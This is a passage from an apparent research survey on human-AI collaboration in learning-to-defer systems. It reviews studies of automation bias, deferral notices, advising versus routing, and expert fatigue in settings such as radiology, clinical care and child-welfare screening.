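The changes in gaze of only about 5% seem too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and taken the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless. That would be automation bias, the term the researchers use. Automation bias and complacency are hard to separate in practice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, while Parasuraman and Manzey see both as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

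Anchoring is the pull of a first number or answer on a later estimate. It does not require trust in the source, and it can shift a judgement partway without replacing it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes something like this but calls it automation bias. Nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm in brain scans, with and without AI marks. When the AI marked harmless vessels, inexperienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the marks. Their ratings moved across the whole scale. Very experienced readers called the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

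If a hospital hides the model's prediction on deferred cases, radiologists can't follow it or anchor on it. But they can still mistake the empty space on the screen for an all-clear, and they may still check less carefully after the system has been right on many cases in a row.

### Announcing a deferral while hiding the prediction

Bondi and colleagues separately varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. The task used photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, which wind and heat trigger so often that about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. A model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and the rejector defers when the score falls within a set interval. The researchers used past human labels to choose this interval, to aim for the highest team accuracy at a deferral rate of about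 1%.

They then recruited 198 people online and showed each 80 deferred pictures. For 20 pictures, participants read only that the AI had deferred. For another 20 they read only its prediction, for 20 they read both, and for 20 they read neither. Participants had practised with ten examples, nine of which the model got right. They did not know that all 80 pictures were deferrals. The table gives their accuracy, and the right-hand column is calculated from averages in the paper.

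| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not announced | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral announced | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, and showing them its prediction lowered it by about 2.5. Both effects were statistically significant, and there was no sign that either depended on the other ($p=.38$ for the interaction).

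Showing the prediction probably did harm because wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, and the researchers had picked pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Compared with pictures that carried no message, a correct prediction shown on its own raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Without seeing the prediction, participants already agreed with the model 69.6% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong, so a wrong prediction could change more answers. Participants were also more likely to adopt the prediction when they were unsure of their own judgement.

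These figures give an estimate of when showing a prediction raises accuracy. If the model is right on a share $a$ of the deferred pictures, the expected change in accuracy is $5.1a-8.7(1-a)$ points, which is zero at $a\approx 0.63$. The model was right on 57.7% of all 1,297 pictures that the rejector deferred from the test set. At that rate, showing predictions would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 in the half-and-half sample. The sampling therefore made the harm look larger than it would have been in use.

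The reason the notice helped is less clear. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not record response times. The notice might also have made people more willing to report a barely visible animal, which would raise accuracy if they had otherwise been too cautious. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants also saw all four kinds of message in the same session, so they may have assumed that a picture without a notice was easy for the AI. In that case, part of the 3.5-point advantage would come from participants taking less care over pictures without a notice, rather than more care over pictures with one. A separate group who had never heard of the AI would have settled this.

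Deferral also looked less worthwhile in the experiment than it had on the past labels. When participants could not see a prediction, they correctly labelled 66.3% of the pictures the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Weighted by the model's accuracy on the full deferred set, that comes to about 60%, barely above the model's own 57.7%. The volunteers who supplied the past labels may have been more practised, but a developer who hired people like these participants would gain little by deferring to them. Two specialists in this dataset also did the survey, and both were more accurate when told the model had deferred, although the other effects differed. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold across datasets and levels of expertise.

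### When the system withholds only some answers

The study by Jabbour and colleagues is closer to clinical practice and less encouraging. They asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to treat cases of acute respiratory failure (severe trouble breathing) drawn from 45 real patients. The usual causes are heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have more than one, so each case calls for separate decisions on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to settle the diagnoses.

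Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw an AI score for all three conditions. The other 134 saw some of the scores and, in place of the rest, a message that the model was deferring to them. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI might or might not have predicted the condition.

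The researchers chose which scores to withhold by comparing the AI's predictions with the known diagnoses, not by using a working rejector. They deliberately also withheld a few correct predictions to make the selection imperfect. The AI was right on about 10% of the 28 predictions they withheld and 91% of the 107 they always showed. This separates the clinicians' response from the quality of the rejector, but no hospital can withhold errors so precisely. A real rejector would show more wrong predictions and hide more correct ones.

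The following results concern only the conditions on which the AI's predictions were faulty.

| | No AI | Faulty predictions shown | Faulty predictions withheld, with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions did significantly worse than without AI on all three measures. Withholding the predictions returned false positives to the no-AI level, but false negatives stayed significantly higher, by 11 points. Accuracy was 55% with the predictions withheld and 62% without AI. This difference was not significant, but that is weak evidence that the two are equal, because Jabbour and colleagues had planned the study to detect a fall of 10 points and it could easily miss a fall of 7. They also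 compared each AI condition only with the no-AI baseline, so they did not test whether withholding the wrong predictions significantly improved accuracy over showing them (55% compared with 50%).

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the AI had found nothing, even though the study had checked their understanding. Or the conditions shown with a score may have come to mind more easily and drawn attention away from the others. Either would make clinicians less likely to treat a condition the AI had deferred on, whether or not the patient had it, so false positives should also have fallen. Under the two-curve model, clinicians with the same original ability who became cautious enough to miss 42% of needed treatments would have treated in about 29% of the decisions where treatment was not needed, but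 the observed rate was 41%.

So the clinicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, which neither explanation predicts. This calculation is rough because the confidence interval for false positives runs from 19% to 68%, and because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each row of the table, so the rows do not combine exactly.

The three patients without AI always came first, so the clinicians' tiredness or impatience, as well as the AI, could have affected the later cases. False negatives rose by about the same amount in both AI groups. Wrong predictions are an obvious cause in one group, but part of the rise could come from something both groups shared. A third group that worked without AI throughout would have shown how much of the rise happens without it.

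The extra false negatives appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used AI at work, whose false-negative rate rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points for those who had. This comparison is exploratory. The researchers did not test it for significance, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Medical training alone did not prevent the effect. Showing physicians the wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 10 points, and withholding the predictions recovered only 2 of those points. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, withholding them recovered 13 of the 18 points lost.

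### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments suggest that people do better when the system hides its bad predictions than when it shows them. Telling people that the system had deferred helped them find animals, but clinicians who were told this missed more treatments than they had without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of answers each case needs. A wildlife picture needs one, so the system hides either its whole prediction or none of it. For a patient with respiratory failure, who needs three, the clinician may see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and a deferral on pneumonia, and must work out what the missing score means alongside the other two. A clinician who has just read that heart failure is likely has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and less reason to look for another.

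This is plausible, but the experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much. Bondi and colleagues compared pictures with and without a notice in the same session, while Jabbour and colleagues compared deferred decisions with earlier ones made before the AI appeared. Bondi's participants were members of the public judging pictures they could barely tell apart, whereas Jabbour's were clinicians performing a task from their work. The clinicians rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI). If concentrating on difficult cases were enough to improve accuracy, as Bondi and colleagues suggest for their participants, the clinicians should have benefited too.

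A direct test would give clinicians the same patients but ask about only one condition. Another option is to make the clinical system work like the wildlife one and hide all three scores whenever one is doubtful. For the 23 patients with faulty predictions, this would hide 41 scores, most of them correct, to remove 28 that are mostly wrong.

### Wrong predictions shown before a decision

Showing experts the model's predictions is risky in a deferral system because the model errs most often on the cases it defers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how strongly radiologists follow incorrect suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all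 correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group lost 37 points, and the least experienced lost 60. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not include readings without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that a simulated system that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases is a poor guide to the size of the effect in practice.

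*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a large trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer caused harm in 12 of the 120 observations where the model was wrong, or 10%. The rate across all 5,264 observations was only 0.2%, which seems to suggest that showing predictions does little harm, but that figure includes the observations where the model was right. A deferral system that showed its predictions on deferred cases would be wrong far more often than this model was, so the 10% would apply to many more readings.

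The effect also depends on the type of error. The screening readers in the eye-tracking study missed many cancers that the AI had left unmarked, but its false marks did not lead them to raise more false alarms. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on normal mammograms with false marks, perhaps because the tool attached a score to each mark and a low score reassured them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also notes reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Drawing readers' attention to marked areas can help when the marks are right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately.

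Seeing a language model's answer can both correct experts' mistakes and introduce new ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then read a language model's answer with its cited sources and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where only the model was right, and gave up their own in 35% of the cases where only they were right.

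The net gain was so large because the model was right in about 87% of these decisions, as calculated from the paper's counts. It would be right less often on deferred cases. On the hospital's 200 hard X-rays, the radiologist is right 80% of the time and the classifier 60%. If the same two rates applied there and their errors were independent, showing the classifier's diagnosis would correct about 15 of the radiologist's mistakes and cause about 23 new ones, lowering accuracy from 80% to about 76%. If the classifier were right on 75% of the images, the rule would still defer, because the radiologist would still be more accurate, but showing the prediction would raise accuracy to almost 83%. This is a reason not to always hide predictions on deferred cases. Real radiologists might rely less on a classifier they knew to be weak, which would reduce both the corrections and the new mistakes.

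Randomised trials with language models also show mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and others in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites another randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave wrong advice.

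### What reduces the harm

Explaining a model's prediction may not help the expert notice bad reasoning. In a 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and others, described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, citations may have made matters worse. Physicians who judged that a citation supported the model's wrong answer abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The citations were not assigned at random, so the model's more persuasive errors may also have been on harder questions. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that citations protect people from wrong answers.

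Another option is to have the expert answer before seeing the model's prediction, so that the prediction cannot anchor the initial judgement, though the final answer can still change. Chanda and colleagues used this order throughout, and their physicians still gave up about a third of their right answers when the model wrongly disagreed. No group saw the model's prediction first, so the study cannot show whether the order reduced that figure. In a 2026 randomised trial, Everett and others compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but collaboration with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone. On present evidence, the more certain benefit of answering first is that the hospital gets an expert answer that the model's prediction has not influenced, which it can use to check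 the expert's term in the deferral rule.

Designers can also force people to reflect, for example by making them wait for the prediction or ask to see it. Buçinca and others reported in 2021 that these measures, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance. Bondi and colleagues point out that this work did not look at deferral. Such measures may not help when the model offers no prediction, because the person then has no advice to accept too quickly.

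Warnings and accountability have some effect. *Check the box!*, a paper on automated personnel selection, describes flight-simulator experiments in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In another experiment, participants who had heard about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than those who had not. Working in crews made no difference. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with these results if instructions reduce the bias without removing it. The evidence on deferral notices is discouraging, since every clinician who received them in the study by Jabbour and colleagues had first confirmed what they meant.

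Suppressing doubtful predictions comes closest to what a deferral system already does. Jabbour and colleagues class a 2023 study of AI suppression by Wang and others as a simulation, meaning that it calculated the benefit from decisions people had made earlier. Their own experiment tested suppression on people who knew that the AI was withholding something. Suppression removed the extra false positives but not the extra false negatives, even though the errors to suppress were selected far more accurately than a real rejector could manage. Whether the remaining false negatives are acceptable depends on the illness. Jabbour and colleagues argue that in respiratory failure, undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment.

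### Choosing the display along with the deferral

Developers could have the deferral rule also choose what to show the expert. The expert's term then becomes $P(m^s=y\mid x)$, the probability that the expert is right on case $x$ with display $s$. For each case, the system picks the display that makes this probability highest and defers if the result is at least the classifier's highest class probability. Sun and colleagues took a step in this direction by testing a variant of learning to defer on chest X-rays that could show radiologists the AI's output. The system could also adapt its advice to how much a particular expert relies on it.

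The data needed to choose among four possible displays are hard to collect. Developers would need to know how the expert would answer each case under all four, but a radiologist's first reading of an image affects later readings. The eye-tracking study compared only two displays and left six weeks between readings. In practice, a hospital would randomly assign displays to deferred cases and compare average accuracy. At an accuracy of around 60%, it would need about 380 cases per display to detect a 10-point difference reliably, and about 3,000 to detect a 3.5-point difference, which is how much the notice improved accuracy in the wildlife study. Bondi and colleagues had almost 4,000 answers for each message because 198 people judged the same pictures. A hospital with a few radiologists could detect a harmful display within a reasonable time, but would struggle to choose between two similarly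 good ones.

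## What if the human makes the final decision and may ignore the model?

So far, the rejector has assigned each X-ray to either the classifier or the radiologist, which is called routing. In advising, the radiologist reads every image, sees the classifier's diagnosis and can adopt or ignore it. Many hospitals, courts and welfare agencies use models only this way, often because a law or professional rule requires a person to decide.

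One formula covers both. On a given case, the team's accuracy is

$$A=a\,q+(1-a)\,h$$

where $a$ is the chance that the person accepts the model's answer, $q$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ is the person's accuracy when rejecting it. A router sets $a$ to 1 on the cases the model keeps and to 0 on the deferred set. With an adviser, $a$ depends on the person, so developers have to estimate it.

### Why average trust is not enough

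Averaged over many cases, the formula becomes

$$\bar A=\bar h+\bar a\,(\bar q-\bar h)+\mathrm{Cov}(a,\;q-h)$$

The middle term depends on how much the person trusts the model overall. The covariance is positive if the person accepts the model's advice more often in cases where the model has the advantage.

This example uses the hospital's 800 easy and 200 hard images again. The classifier is right on 95% of the easy images and 60% of the hard ones, while the radiologist is right on 94% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones. In the three advising rows below, the radiologist accepts 80% of the classifier's diagnoses overall. Within each group of images, the radiologist accepts right and wrong diagnoses equally often.

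| Arrangement | Easy images correct | Hard images correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Radiologist alone | 752 | 160 | 912 |
| Router that defers the hard images | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Adviser, accepted on 100% of easy and 0% of hard | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Adviser, accepted on 80% of both | 758 | 128 | 886 |
| Adviser, accepted on 75% of easy and 100% of hard | 758 | 120 | 878 |

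With the same average trust, the number of correct diagnoses ranges from 878 to 920. In two of the three advising rows, the radiologist would do better without the classifier.

An adviser can beat the router only if the radiologist can tell good advice from bad within a group. Let $a_+$ be the chance of adopting the model's answer when only the model is right, and $a_-$ the chance when only the person is right. If their errors are independent, advice raises the person's accuracy when

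$$\frac{a_+}{a_-}>\frac{h/(1-h)}{q/(1-q)}$$

On the hard images the right-hand side is 2.7, so the radiologist would have to adopt good corrections 2.7 times as often as bad ones. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues adopted good corrections only 1.8 times as often (64% against 35%). On the easy images the required ratio is only 0.8.

If those two adoption rates held throughout, the hospital would get about 921 correct diagnoses, one more than with the router, but the radiologist would read 1,000 images instead of 200. Showing the classifier's diagnosis only on the easy images would raise the total to about 928. If the radiologist adopted every good correction and no bad ones, the total would reach 982. At best, advising could therefore produce many more correct diagnoses than routing, but this depends on the radiologist's ability to tell good corrections from bad ones, which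 routing doesn't require.

### Experiments on human-AI combinations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared each human-AI combination with whichever did better alone, the humans or the AI, using Hedges' $g$, which expresses differences in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two ($g=-0.23$, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than humans alone ($g=0.64$).

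The result differed significantly by type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-model combinations performed worse than the better of the two alone ($g=-0.27$). When people created open-ended content, the estimate was positive ($g=0.19$) but not significantly different from zero, since it rested on only 34 effect sizes. Deferral problems are nearly all decisions, so the negative estimate is the relevant one here.

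It mattered even more who was better alone. Where humans were better, the combination beat both ($g=0.46$), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Humans alone | Together |
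|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula gives the hotel result if people accepted about 78% of the predictions without telling good from bad. If errors were independent, people would have had to reject the AI's wrong predictions more than 2.2 times as often as its right ones to beat it. No constant acceptance rate can explain the bird result, because a weighted average of 73 and 81 cannot reach 90. If errors were independent there too, people must have adopted good corrections at least 4.5 times as often as bad ones.

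These averages are weak evidence for choosing between advising and routing. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided sub-tasks between human and AI in advance. The estimate from those three was positive ($g=0.22$), but its interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is compatible with a sizeable loss or a large gain. The comparison is also strict because it picks the better performer after the results are in. When the two are close, chance will tend to inflate the better one's score.

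*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a successor covering newer systems, is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who used AI agents to search for, screen and extract experiments on generative AI. Its set of studies is almost entirely different. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone ($g=0.53$, from 1,955 effect sizes) and worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g=-0.35$, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate uses only the 171 effect sizes from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better in studies where the human and AI divided the work, but this comparison is exploratory, and those studies may differ in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so its error rate is uncertain.

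### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The best field evidence for letting people ignore a model comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from administrative records. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system labelled the report a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

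For some time the system wrongly read certain inputs as zero, so some displayed scores were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the correct scores. Workers had taken the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the reports that warranted the mandatory label before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed near 45%. But they did not follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

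Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the other investigated reports in that range. In the formula, $a$ fell where $q$ was low.

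The errors in the scores were unusually easy to catch. Workers had heard the call and could still see the correct records in their own data system, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. An erroneous zero hides part of a family's history, so the underestimated reports probably came disproportionately from families with long records, and workers might have investigated those reports whatever the score. Workers would have no such clues if a model had correct inputs and still predicted badly. Still, the hotline case suggests that more of the software's mistakes would have affected families if workers had been required to follow the score.

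De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions, so they cannot say which feature of the workplace helped most. They suspect it mattered that workers saw only the score. A list of the score's inputs might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they did not need to look at the original records.

### Training the model for the person who will use it

If people accept only some of a model's answers, its accuracy on the rest is wasted. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, therefore train the model for the team's expected payoff. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and solving the case oneself costs an extra $\lambda$ in effort. A rational person accepts the model's answer when its stated confidence is at least

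$$c=h-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and solving a case takes the person effort worth half a point. A person who never errs will then accept the model's recommendation when its confidence is at least 75%, and solve the case themselves otherwise. Training can therefore sacrifice accuracy on cases below that threshold, which the person will solve anyway, to gain accuracy on cases above it.

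A linear model trained this way to predict deaths in hospital lost 0.4 points of accuracy, while its expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But its actual payoff, counted from right and wrong decisions, fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The actual payoff fell on all four real datasets for both types of model that Bansal and colleagues tried. The expected payoff rises when a model is more confident in a right answer, but the extra confidence doesn't help the patient. The researchers did not test the method with people. It requires knowing the person's accuracy, the penalty for their effort and how confident the model must be before they start to accept its answers, and it assumes that they take the model's confidence at face value.

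Mozannar and others proposed in 2022 instead to teach the person where the model fails. Before the work starts, the person studies a few examples that show where the model is reliable and where it isn't. If a radiologist in the hospital who had accepted 80% of the model's diagnoses learned to accept only 30% on hard images, they would get 148 of the 200 right instead of 128. To choose good examples, developers need to know what the person already believes about the model and how widely they will generalise from each example.

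### Advising only some of the time

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, let the person answer first and show the model's answer only if it is likely to be better than the person's. They trained this advising rule on past predictions by 250 people. Its inputs are the case, the model's answer and the person's initial answer. They then tested the rule on new participants in an experiment with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to violate the terms of their pretrial release.

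The table gives an accuracy score in which 1 is perfect and larger errors count disproportionately more. The last column gives the share of differing advice that participants adopted exactly.

| Advice after the initial answer | Score | Advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| At random, as often as the rule expected to give it | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| When the trained rule predicts a benefit | 0.781 | 73.5% |
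| Whenever the model is in fact more accurate | 0.825 | 72.3% |

The trained rule did better than constant advice, but the model alone scored about 0.80. On a score that counts errors in proportion to their size, participants with the trained rule did slightly better than the model. If the estimates are turned into high-risk and low-risk labels, false alarms fell from 38% with constant advice to 23% with the trained rule, but the share of actual violators labelled low-risk rose from 42% to 51%. A court that cares more about missed violators than false alarms could prefer constant advice.

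This design needs the person's unaided answer on every case, so it saves no labour. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes a related system, Modiste, that learns during use which form of support leads each person to make the fewest errors, rather than applying one fixed rule to everyone.

### Limiting the choices or giving no answer

Straitouri and others avoid the question of acceptance by having the person choose from a prediction set, a shortlist that the system builds to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. If the set contains the right answer 95% of the time and the person then picks it 90% of the time, accuracy is 85.5%. A larger set leaves out the right answer less often but gives less help. Finding the best size requires an estimate of how often this person confuses each answer with the others in the set.

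The gain depends on having many possible answers. When there are only two, as when a radiologist judges whether a heart is enlarged, a set with one diagnosis makes the decision and a set with both gives no help, so the method amounts to routing each case to the model or the radiologist. Requiring the person to choose from the set also prevents them from correcting the system, as the Allegheny workers could, when the right answer is missing.

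In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024) object that routing leaves people without help on the hardest cases and encourages them to over-rely on the machine in the others. In their alternative, learning to guide, the person decides every case, and the machine describes relevant features of the image in text without suggesting a decision. They start with a captioning model. They then train a second model on a modest number of rated decisions to predict how well someone would decide with a given text, and use its predictions to train the captioning model further.

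Since there is no answer to accept, $a$ drops out, and the team's accuracy is the person's accuracy with that text. Developers therefore need to have decisions that people made with guidance rated, either against a gold standard or by another expert. Banerjee and colleagues seem to go too far in claiming that leaving every decision to the human prevents automation bias by construction. A false description of a shadow on the lung can mislead a radiologist as a false diagnosis can, and they accept that their guidance may contain untrue statements.

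Guidance that covers every possible condition can also be hard to digest. In *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) shorten it by limiting the text to a selected set of outcomes, and they cap the rate at which this set omits conditions that are present. The set resembles a prediction set, except that the person can still choose an answer outside it.

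### Choosing the expert and the information together

Montreuil and colleagues return to routing but let the system also decide what information each expert receives. Suppose a general radiologist errs on 20% of some group of images, or 8% with the patient's history, and a specialist errs on 12%. The system adds a penalty of 5 points for obtaining the history and 4 points for consulting the specialist instead of the generalist. The total is 13 for the generalist with the history and 16 for the specialist, so the generalist should get the image. If neither had the history, the generalist's total would be 20 and the specialist would be the better choice.

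The rule is simple, but a natural way of training it, which multiplies a surrogate loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the information, fails. Montreuil and colleagues give an example where one expert has a loss of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has a loss of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. With exponential surrogates, the product scores the first expert at 0.60 and the second at 0.40, and the lower score wins, so it picks the second. The first expert's high loss with the information counts against it, even though nobody would choose that option. The method Montreuil and colleagues propose estimates each option's error rate separately for cases where a fixed reference expert succeeds and cases where it fails, then averages the two.

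Their theory treats experts as fixed functions of the input and the information they receive. During training, any expert can answer the same case without added information and again with each acquired source. Software can do this, but a radiologist who has read the patient's history cannot go back to judging the image without it. With human experts, developers would have to vary the information shown across people or cases and estimate how each person responds to each source.

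### Does an estimate of reliance stay valid?

People change how they use a model as they see its results. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, across 50 trials, whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were equally common, so participants could rely only on the AI's stated confidence and on feedback after each trial. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was reasonably calibrated, too high, too low, or reversed, so that high confidence meant it was probably wrong.

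| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning by assuming that a person converts stated confidence $c_t$ on trial $t$ into a perceived chance $v_t$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}=b_t+w_t\log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

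Here $b_t$ is general trust and $w_t$ is sensitivity to the confidence signal. After each trial, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. In the overconfident group, $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9. According to the model, these participants at first interpreted a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and by the end as a 13% chance.

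A reliance model fitted to the first ten trials would thus be badly wrong 40 trials later, and in different ways for different people. In the reversed group, 44% of participants never learned to use the signal well, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. The setting was favourable for learning, since participants got immediate feedback and had no competing judgement of their own. A radiologist who learns the true diagnosis weeks later, or never, will probably adjust more slowly and less accurately.

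Warnings are not a reliable substitute for experience with an AI. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that support for calibrating trust appropriately lowered people's trust in an overconfident AI, but also lowered their trust in an underconfident one, whose answers are more reliable than its stated confidence suggests.

Reliance also depends on the advising policy. In Noti and Chen's experiment, participants who received advice at random intervals followed more than twice as large a share of it as participants who always received it. Advice quality cannot easily explain the gap, since the random advice was no better chosen. Within the random group, people who received less advice also followed a larger share of it. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, but caution that their design doesn't isolate the cause of the gap between groups.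 If developers estimated $a$ under constant advice and then switched to occasional advice, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

The person's own accuracy, $h$, can also change. Participants without advice put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and were more accurate than usual when they did. The model never predicted zero. Participants who always saw its advice picked up this pattern and almost never predicted zero either, so they lost an advantage that people had without the advice.

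A wrong estimate of which advice the human will accept does the most damage after developers have trained the model around it. Suppose a hospital believes that its radiologist accepts every easy diagnosis and no hard ones. It retrains the classifier, which raises accuracy to 96% on easy images but lowers it to 50% on hard ones, and expects 928 correct diagnoses instead of 920. If a long run of good advice leads the radiologist to accept half the hard diagnoses too, the total is 898. With the same pattern of acceptance, the old classifier would have given 900, and the radiologist working alone would have got 912 right.

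The hospital can watch for this by having the radiologist answer a random sample of images before seeing the classifier's diagnosis. In 200 hard images, only the radiologist would be right on about 64. That is enough to estimate, to within about 6 points, a 35% chance that the radiologist gives up a right answer, so the hospital would probably notice a rise to 50%. Detecting a drift of 5 points would take several such samples, and the radiologist might change again before the hospital had collected them.

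## Can a deferral rule allow for an expert who tires?

A radiologist's accuracy may also change within a single afternoon, whatever the classifier does. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the fall in detection performance over the course of a monitoring task. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, trace the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock for two hours and report whenever its hand jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also fell after half an hour.

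If radiologists follow the same pattern, the expert's term in the deferral rule should fall as the session goes on, so that the system keeps more cases late in the day. Before building that in, developers need to know whether radiologists' accuracy falls, and by how much.

### What happens to radiologists during a session

Most vigilance experiments gave novices abstract tasks, and according to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, differences in expertise, task and importance may limit how well the results carry over to radiologists. In a 2020 study by Alshabibi and others, 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Specificity was 82.74% in the early morning, 71.70% in the late morning, above 81% in the mid-afternoon and near 74% in the late afternoon. Sensitivity to lesions showed no reliable change. The analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but the late-morning readers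 may have differed from the early-morning readers in other ways.

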